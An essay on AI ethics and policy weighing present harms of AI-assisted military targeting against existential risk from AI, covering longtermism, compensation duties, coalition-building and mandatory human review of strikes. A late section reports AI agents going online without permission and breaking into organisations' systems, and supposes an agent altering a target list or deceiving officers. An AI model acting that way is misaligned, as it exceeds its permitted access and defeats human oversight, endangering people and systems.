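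An army that says it did nothing wrong because its strike was lawful may still have a duty to repair the harm. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker, caught in a blizzard, who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to survive. She is justified, but she should still pay the owner. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan often paid the families of dead civilians without admitting fault. Frick's theory may not explain such a duty well. It is not much of an answer to tell the parents of a child killed by a bomb that the risk looked small beforehand, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that an approach based on prospects fails to show that people deserve compensation when a useful but risky activity harms them.

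The most serious objection to the argument from responsibility is that the duty not to kill also protects people in the future. If an AI company builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, it will be responsible for those deaths. A company that builds the most advanced models and also supplies an army therefore has strong duties to both present victims and future people. Present victims have an additional claim to repair, but nobody could make amends for extinction, so preventing it matters all the more. The argument sets priorities more clearly for an army that uses AI to choose targets but plays no part in building superintelligence.

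These duties are strongest for governments that order attacks, officers who approve targets and companies that knowingly supply the tools. Employees, investors and voters have a smaller share, although a voter who opposed the war may have to do little more than try to change her government's policy. A foundation with no money in these companies has no such duty, nor does a researcher in an uninvolved country who studies how AI might escape human control. They have only the ordinary duty to help people, which doesn't determine whom they should help first. It is therefore fairer to criticise Amodei than an independent academic for ignoring AI targeting.

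Stopping the harm also needn't take resources from work on preventing catastrophe. An officer who spends ten minutes on a target instead of 20 seconds takes no resources from an AI safety laboratory. A company that ended a military contract might lose money it would have spent on safety research, but that wouldn't excuse keeping the contract, just as a similar loss wouldn't excuse Ross's driver.

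### People who do not exist yet

Longtermists would also count future people in Programme B's favour. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the roughly 5,000 years of recorded history with how long humanity could last. If our species survives as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth may remain habitable for a billion. Curran reports a very conservative calculation of theirs on which we should expect at least 100 trillion future people. If extinction would prevent all those lives, Programme B's one-in-100,000 chance of averting it is worth a billion future lives in expectation, as well as the 80,000 present ones.

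Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Thornley's *Summary* distinguishes two versions of this claim, one about which actions have the most value and one about what people ought to do. The second needs further argument, because people are sometimes permitted to do less good than they could. To support it, Greaves and MacAskill argue that when so much is at stake, people ought to choose something close to the best option, provided that this doesn't seriously violate anyone's rights or demand too great a personal sacrifice. This proviso lets a longtermist agree that an army must stop wrongfully killing civilians.

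One reply is that people who never exist are not wronged. If humanity dies out in 2036, nobody will exist in 2136 to have a complaint. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the underlying idea in the 1970s, writing that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Contractualism can lead to a similar view. Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that only actual people can provide the reasons that matter to contractualists, so the claims of people we know exist take priority over claims that may belong to nobody.

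This reply has a well-known difficulty. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live briefly and in agony. If her suffering counts against creating her, it is hard to explain why another child's happiness wouldn't count in favour of creating him. Pointing out that the suffering child would exist to complain, while the happy child who is never born would not, restates the difference without explaining why only complaints should count. The reply also doesn't answer concerns about futures in which people exist but live badly, such as under a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI.

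One can also accept that future lives matter but dispute the arithmetic. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, says that longtermists often confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all time, ignore the other dangers that would remain, and neglect how populations change. To illustrate the second mistake, suppose every later century carries a 10% risk of extinction and 10 billion people are born in each. If we survive this century, we can expect about nine more, with 90 billion people in them instead of 100 trillion. Programme B would then save about 900,000 future lives in expectation, not a billion. So the larger someone thinks the risk of extinction is, the more it matters whether that risk will soon fall to almost nothing, because otherwise humanity can expect a fairly short future even if it survives this century.

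A third way to resist longtermism is to refuse to add up people's claims. Curran's version allows that future people matter as much as present ones. Even if all 100 trillion future people have full claims, Programme B improves each one's prospects by only a tiny amount.

However, only this last reply favours Programme A over B. Even if we ignore future people, B still saves 80,000 people alive today, and more with Thorstad's correction. A critic of longtermism who wants to put existing harms first therefore needs another argument.

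### Who should put existing harms first

For a foundation that had no part in the harm, the best such argument is that a person at serious risk may have a stronger claim than many people who each gain very little. This can justify choosing A when the totals are fairly close or when B's figures rest on a guess, but it doesn't justify always putting existing harms first. By the same reasoning, the foundation would have to help a smaller group first if a future harm threatened them more severely. If the superforecasters' estimate is right, A prevents more expected deaths than B, so the case for A doesn't depend on contractualism.

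An army that has bombed a school has a more specific reason to put present victims first. It must repair the harm it caused and avoid repeating it, however large the risk of extinction. Its government can still fund research on future catastrophes, but that research doesn't excuse it from answering the victims' families.

An AI company that supplies such an army has a duty to address both the dangers of its future models and what its customers do with its present ones. It would be wrong to neglect either duty for the sake of the other, even though people are dying now.

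## Measures that serve both concerns, and where the two conflict

Many people who write about AI think duties to present and future victims rarely conflict, because the same work often protects both groups. They have a good case for some measures, but the overlap is smaller in war than in most other fields.

### Present harms that make catastrophe more likely

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential risk factor* for something that wouldn't destroy humanity's future by itself but makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that existing AI can be a risk factor too.

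They describe several routes to disaster that don't require superintelligence. If states race each other to build AI, developers may skimp on safety, less money may go to reducing other dangers, and the rivalry may end in nuclear war. AI surveillance could keep a repressive government in power permanently. Social media algorithms that spread falsehoods could make it harder to get people to cooperate in a pandemic. By their count, tension between states affects five of the six dangers considered. They call such comparisons "speculative at best" because they have no probabilities for any of these routes.

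*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a catastrophe made up entirely of harms like these. Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligence causes one sudden disaster, from *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. She imagines a world in 2040 where deepfakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

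The last step is the weakest. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is so interconnected that a local crisis can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Covid is also an awkward example, because most economies recovered within a few years.

These arguments give someone who cares only about extinction a reason to care about some present harms, but that reason doesn't apply equally to all victims of AI-enabled violence. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo could have started a fight between two nuclear powers, so preventing such errors plausibly reduces existential risk. Bombing a family in Gaza is much less likely to start a fight like that. There may be an indirect link, if an army got used to approving strikes hastily and kept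 doing it in a war against a nuclear power. But a person who protected present victims only because their deaths might lead to something worse would do a lot to prevent errors like the ship report and very little to protect the family.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People can agree on a practical measure, such as a law, while still disagreeing about the principles behind it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an *incompletely theorised agreement*, a term from constitutional law. They recommend it when the dispute over principles won't end soon and the practical problem can't wait, and they give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. They suggest such an agreement on military AI, because activists, lawyers and groups such as the Future of Life Institute had already worked together on the issue for years. Some worried about weapons that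 armies were about to buy, and others about much more advanced AI.

Stix and Maas support their advice with historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting these defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to influence policy. A few chosen cases can't show that united groups usually win. The campaign against autonomous weapons has been fairly united, but it didn't secure treaty negotiations in November.

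More recently, two camps with a wider disagreement, over superintelligence, have agreed on some safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, after which their assumptions about what it can't do will no longer matter. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and coauthors from the other camp report that both sides would stop AI from controlling critical systems on its own, make developers more transparent and have outsiders audit them. If weapons count as critical systems, both sides already oppose letting AI control them on its own.

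Some people who fear extinction from AI want to keep that cause separate from other concerns about AI. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn of extinction by AI, who wants separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly. Others told Albergotti that "safety" could become a partisan word if it also covered bias and diversity. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, favors a broad definition. She thinks it makes coalitions easier to build, because experts in security, engineering and ethics can see that their work counts, and legislators can write rules about failures they can observe without taking a position on superintelligence. She and a colleague reviewed 383 papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found that very few dealt with extinction.

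Yudkowsky objects to a shared name, which an incompletely theorised agreement doesn't need. Stix and Maas give more serious warnings about their own proposal. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. It may also be too vague to commit anyone to anything. "Meaningful human control" has this problem, since a hundred governments can endorse the phrase without agreeing on whether 20 seconds is meaningful.

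### Resilience against any disaster

Narayanan and Kapoor offer another way to serve both concerns. In an October 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they agree with people who fear catastrophe on one point, that governments spend far too little on *resilience*, the ability to withstand a disaster and recover from it. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have recommended preparations for the next one, but governments never made most of those preparations. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation.

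They think cybersecurity is in a worse state. Its specialists rarely study how cascading failures might take down most of the internet, and the insurance market Lloyd's won't cover severe attacks backed by a state. A hospital with working backups is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, an army or an AI that nobody controls.

Resilience also restricts fewer people than most other measures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limits on what AI companies may release burden the people who make a tool rather than those who misuse it, and deprive the public of its benefits. But if the AI Futures Project is right about how fast AI will advance, better backups may not protect anyone for long.

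Resilience does less for people under bombardment. More surgeons and shelters save lives in any war, but a spare generator that keeps a hospital running after a cyberattack doesn't protect the hospital from an air force that can come back the next day. For these people, measures that take effect before the attacker fires matter more.

### Testing the idea on human review

Suppose the law required effective human review before any strike on a target that AI had proposed. A named officer would have to examine evidence from outside the database that produced the target and write down the reasons for any approval. The officer would also need enough time for the review and the freedom to refuse. These requirements would be much stricter than the check that American and Russian delegates removed from the Geneva draft in September.

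For people under fire now, the main benefit would be fewer mistakes about who or what a target is. Spending ten minutes checking each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list would have taken about 6,200 hours, or eight working days for 100 officers. If 10% of the names were wrong and the officers had caught half the errors, they would have removed about 1,850 men from the list, and those men's families would have been safer too. Review would probably also have spared the school at Minab.

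Those figures hold only if ten minutes is long enough and officers don't learn to agree with the software by default. An army could test whether officers do this by adding known errors to the list and counting how many each officer rejects. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by sometimes adding an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a bag. The figure of "half" is a guess until an army runs such a test and publishes the results.

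Review would not protect the neighbours of a fighter whom the software had correctly identified. To protect them, the army would have to accept fewer bystander deaths.

Review could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI later. It would keep weapons from firing on a machine's judgement alone and preserve an army of people who can refuse an inhumane order. Amodei fears that drones will replace such an army. Officials prevented one possible war when they looked at the evidence and called off the boarding of the Chinese ship with planes already in the air. A duty to review only strikes would not have required that check, so the duty should cover any use of force against another state.

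The benefit shrinks as AI improves. A system much cleverer than the officers could show them evidence that they had no way to recognise as false. It might also not need air strikes if it could get what it wanted by hacking. Review is therefore better protection against a mistaken war, or a ruler with obedient machines, than against the superintelligence that worries Hubinger.

The money is a minor problem. If two people had each spent an hour on each of 1,000 sites in Iran, the work would have taken 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 people. At $100 an hour, it would have cost $200,000, a fraction of the price of one Tomahawk. Finding 50 qualified people might have been harder after the Pentagon's cuts.

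Delay is the more serious drawback. A crew that fires rockets at a town may drive away within minutes, and if it escapes because an officer is still checking the target, people in the town may die. Nobody has time to review a decision to shoot down an incoming missile, so the law would need an exception for defences that shoot down projectiles, and armies would have a reason to apply it too broadly.

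Both camps could support this duty today, but perhaps not forever. If Heller's hypothetical came true and software working alone killed fewer civilians, someone who cared only about people under fire would have to drop the review, while someone who feared losing control of AI would want to keep it. Stix and Maas warn about this kind of breakdown, so the two camps would do well to discuss it before they campaign together.

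### A hypothetical harm that happened

For years, an AI system breaking into other people's computers without being told to was a standard example of a hypothetical harm, but in 2026 it became an existing one. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that within two months several companies disclosed incidents in which their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had gone online without permission and done things nobody had approved. In one case, swarms of agents that were being tested worked together to break into real organisations' systems and alerted no one.

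Anyone who dismissed all hypothetical harms in 2025 would have dismissed the break-ins a few months before they happened. The harm was modest, and AI as Normal Technology observes that the break-ins did no known harm to ordinary people and got far less attention than Coxon's later predictions. The break-ins support one claim in the argument for catastrophe, that agents may take access nobody gave them, but they don't support the claim that agents could overpower everyone.

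They do make it harder to divide AI's dangers into two categories. Armies already use models from some of the companies that disclosed such incidents. If an agent with access to a military network altered a target list to finish its task sooner, the people who died would be victims of both AI-enabled violence and a loss of control. No one has reported this happening. Research that showed a company how to prevent it would serve both concerns.

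### Limited time, money and staff

Even when two measures are compatible, a legislature may have time for only one. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in that time. He says that Anthropic and other safety advocates have therefore concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effect on jobs. None of these measures concerns how an army chooses its targets.

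Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, wants legislators to separate powerful AI from "Boring AI", leave the boring kind mostly alone, and intervene only against proven risks from the most advanced systems. He doesn't discuss war, but Lavender fits his definition of Boring AI, so legislators who followed his approach would mostly leave it alone, even though the evidence that it has harmed people is better than the evidence for most dangers from advanced AI.

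Legislators sometimes trade one concern against the other. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft bill that two members of the House of Representatives presented in the summer of 2026. It would make the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthen the federal centre that works on AI standards. In exchange, it would override many other state laws on AI. Someone who fears catastrophe could reasonably accept that deal, but people whom the overridden laws protect from existing harms could be worse off.

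Money may follow the same pattern. Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when their companies go public, and to spend some of that wealth on AI safety politics, where only a handful of organisations in Washington are ready to use it. Most of these donors probably don't have groups that investigate air strikes in mind. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field has deliberately excluded the public and should give up some control of its message to win broader support. That might draw more attention to existing harms, but the test of messages on American voters suggests the public would ask for action on jobs and children before it asked about targeting.

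Strict control of the most advanced AI creates a different conflict. Kasirzadeh would combine central oversight of decisive risk, similar to the system meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, with many separate bodies that each watch one sector for accumulative risk. But the nuclear treaty let five states keep their bombs, and a similar arrangement for AI could leave the best systems with governments whose armies already use AI to choose targets. The Nation's proposal to nationalise the AI companies has the same drawback, since it would hand the companies to the government that bombed the school at Minab.

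### Arming democracies against a future danger

A measure meant to prevent a future harm can also add to violence now. Amodei fears that an autocracy with powerful AI could dominate its own people and then the rest of the world, perhaps permanently. If only countries with comparable AI could resist it, democracies have to build theirs first, and they can't wait until the danger is obvious. He therefore argues in his January essay that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the tools he fears most in an autocrat's hands are swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that advises on strategy.

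Ukraine is the best example for his side. Drones that help an invaded democracy defend its cities protect people alive now and may also discourage the next invasion.

Critics of military AI answer that democracies don't wait for an autocracy to attack before using these tools. About a month after Amodei published his essay, American forces used Maven, which included his company's model, to open a war on Iran. Iran's government is an autocracy, but the girls at Minab were its subjects and had no part in its decisions. Arming against an autocracy can mean killing the people it oppresses, and the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had made a similar point about the Chinese.

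Other critics doubt that the race makes sense. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies to a later post by Amodei, but his questions also apply to the January essay. He agrees that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. But he asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also decide wars. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. If AI became powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that Americans would still control it. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, worries about AI more than Amodei does and rejects the essay's adversarial framing, though he supports limits on chip exports.

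If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right about arms races, the policy might cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, because developers in a hurry take less care over safety. Amodei could reply that a race is already under way and that losing it would be worse. Neither side can prove its case, because both arguments depend on what China's government would do in situations that haven't arisen.

Still, the argument for deterrence doesn't justify everything armies have done with AI. The United States may need fast targeting software to deter an attack on Taiwan, but Israel's army didn't need to approve names in 20 seconds to deter anyone from using superintelligence to attack a democracy. A government could accept everything Amodei says about autocracies and still require a proper review of every strike it plans in advance, such as the strikes on fixed sites in Iran.

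The conflict is hardest to avoid in a war between evenly matched armies, where one that checked every target might lose to one that didn't. Supporters of review would then have to accept a greater risk of defeat by an autocracy, and supporters of speed more people being killed by mistake.
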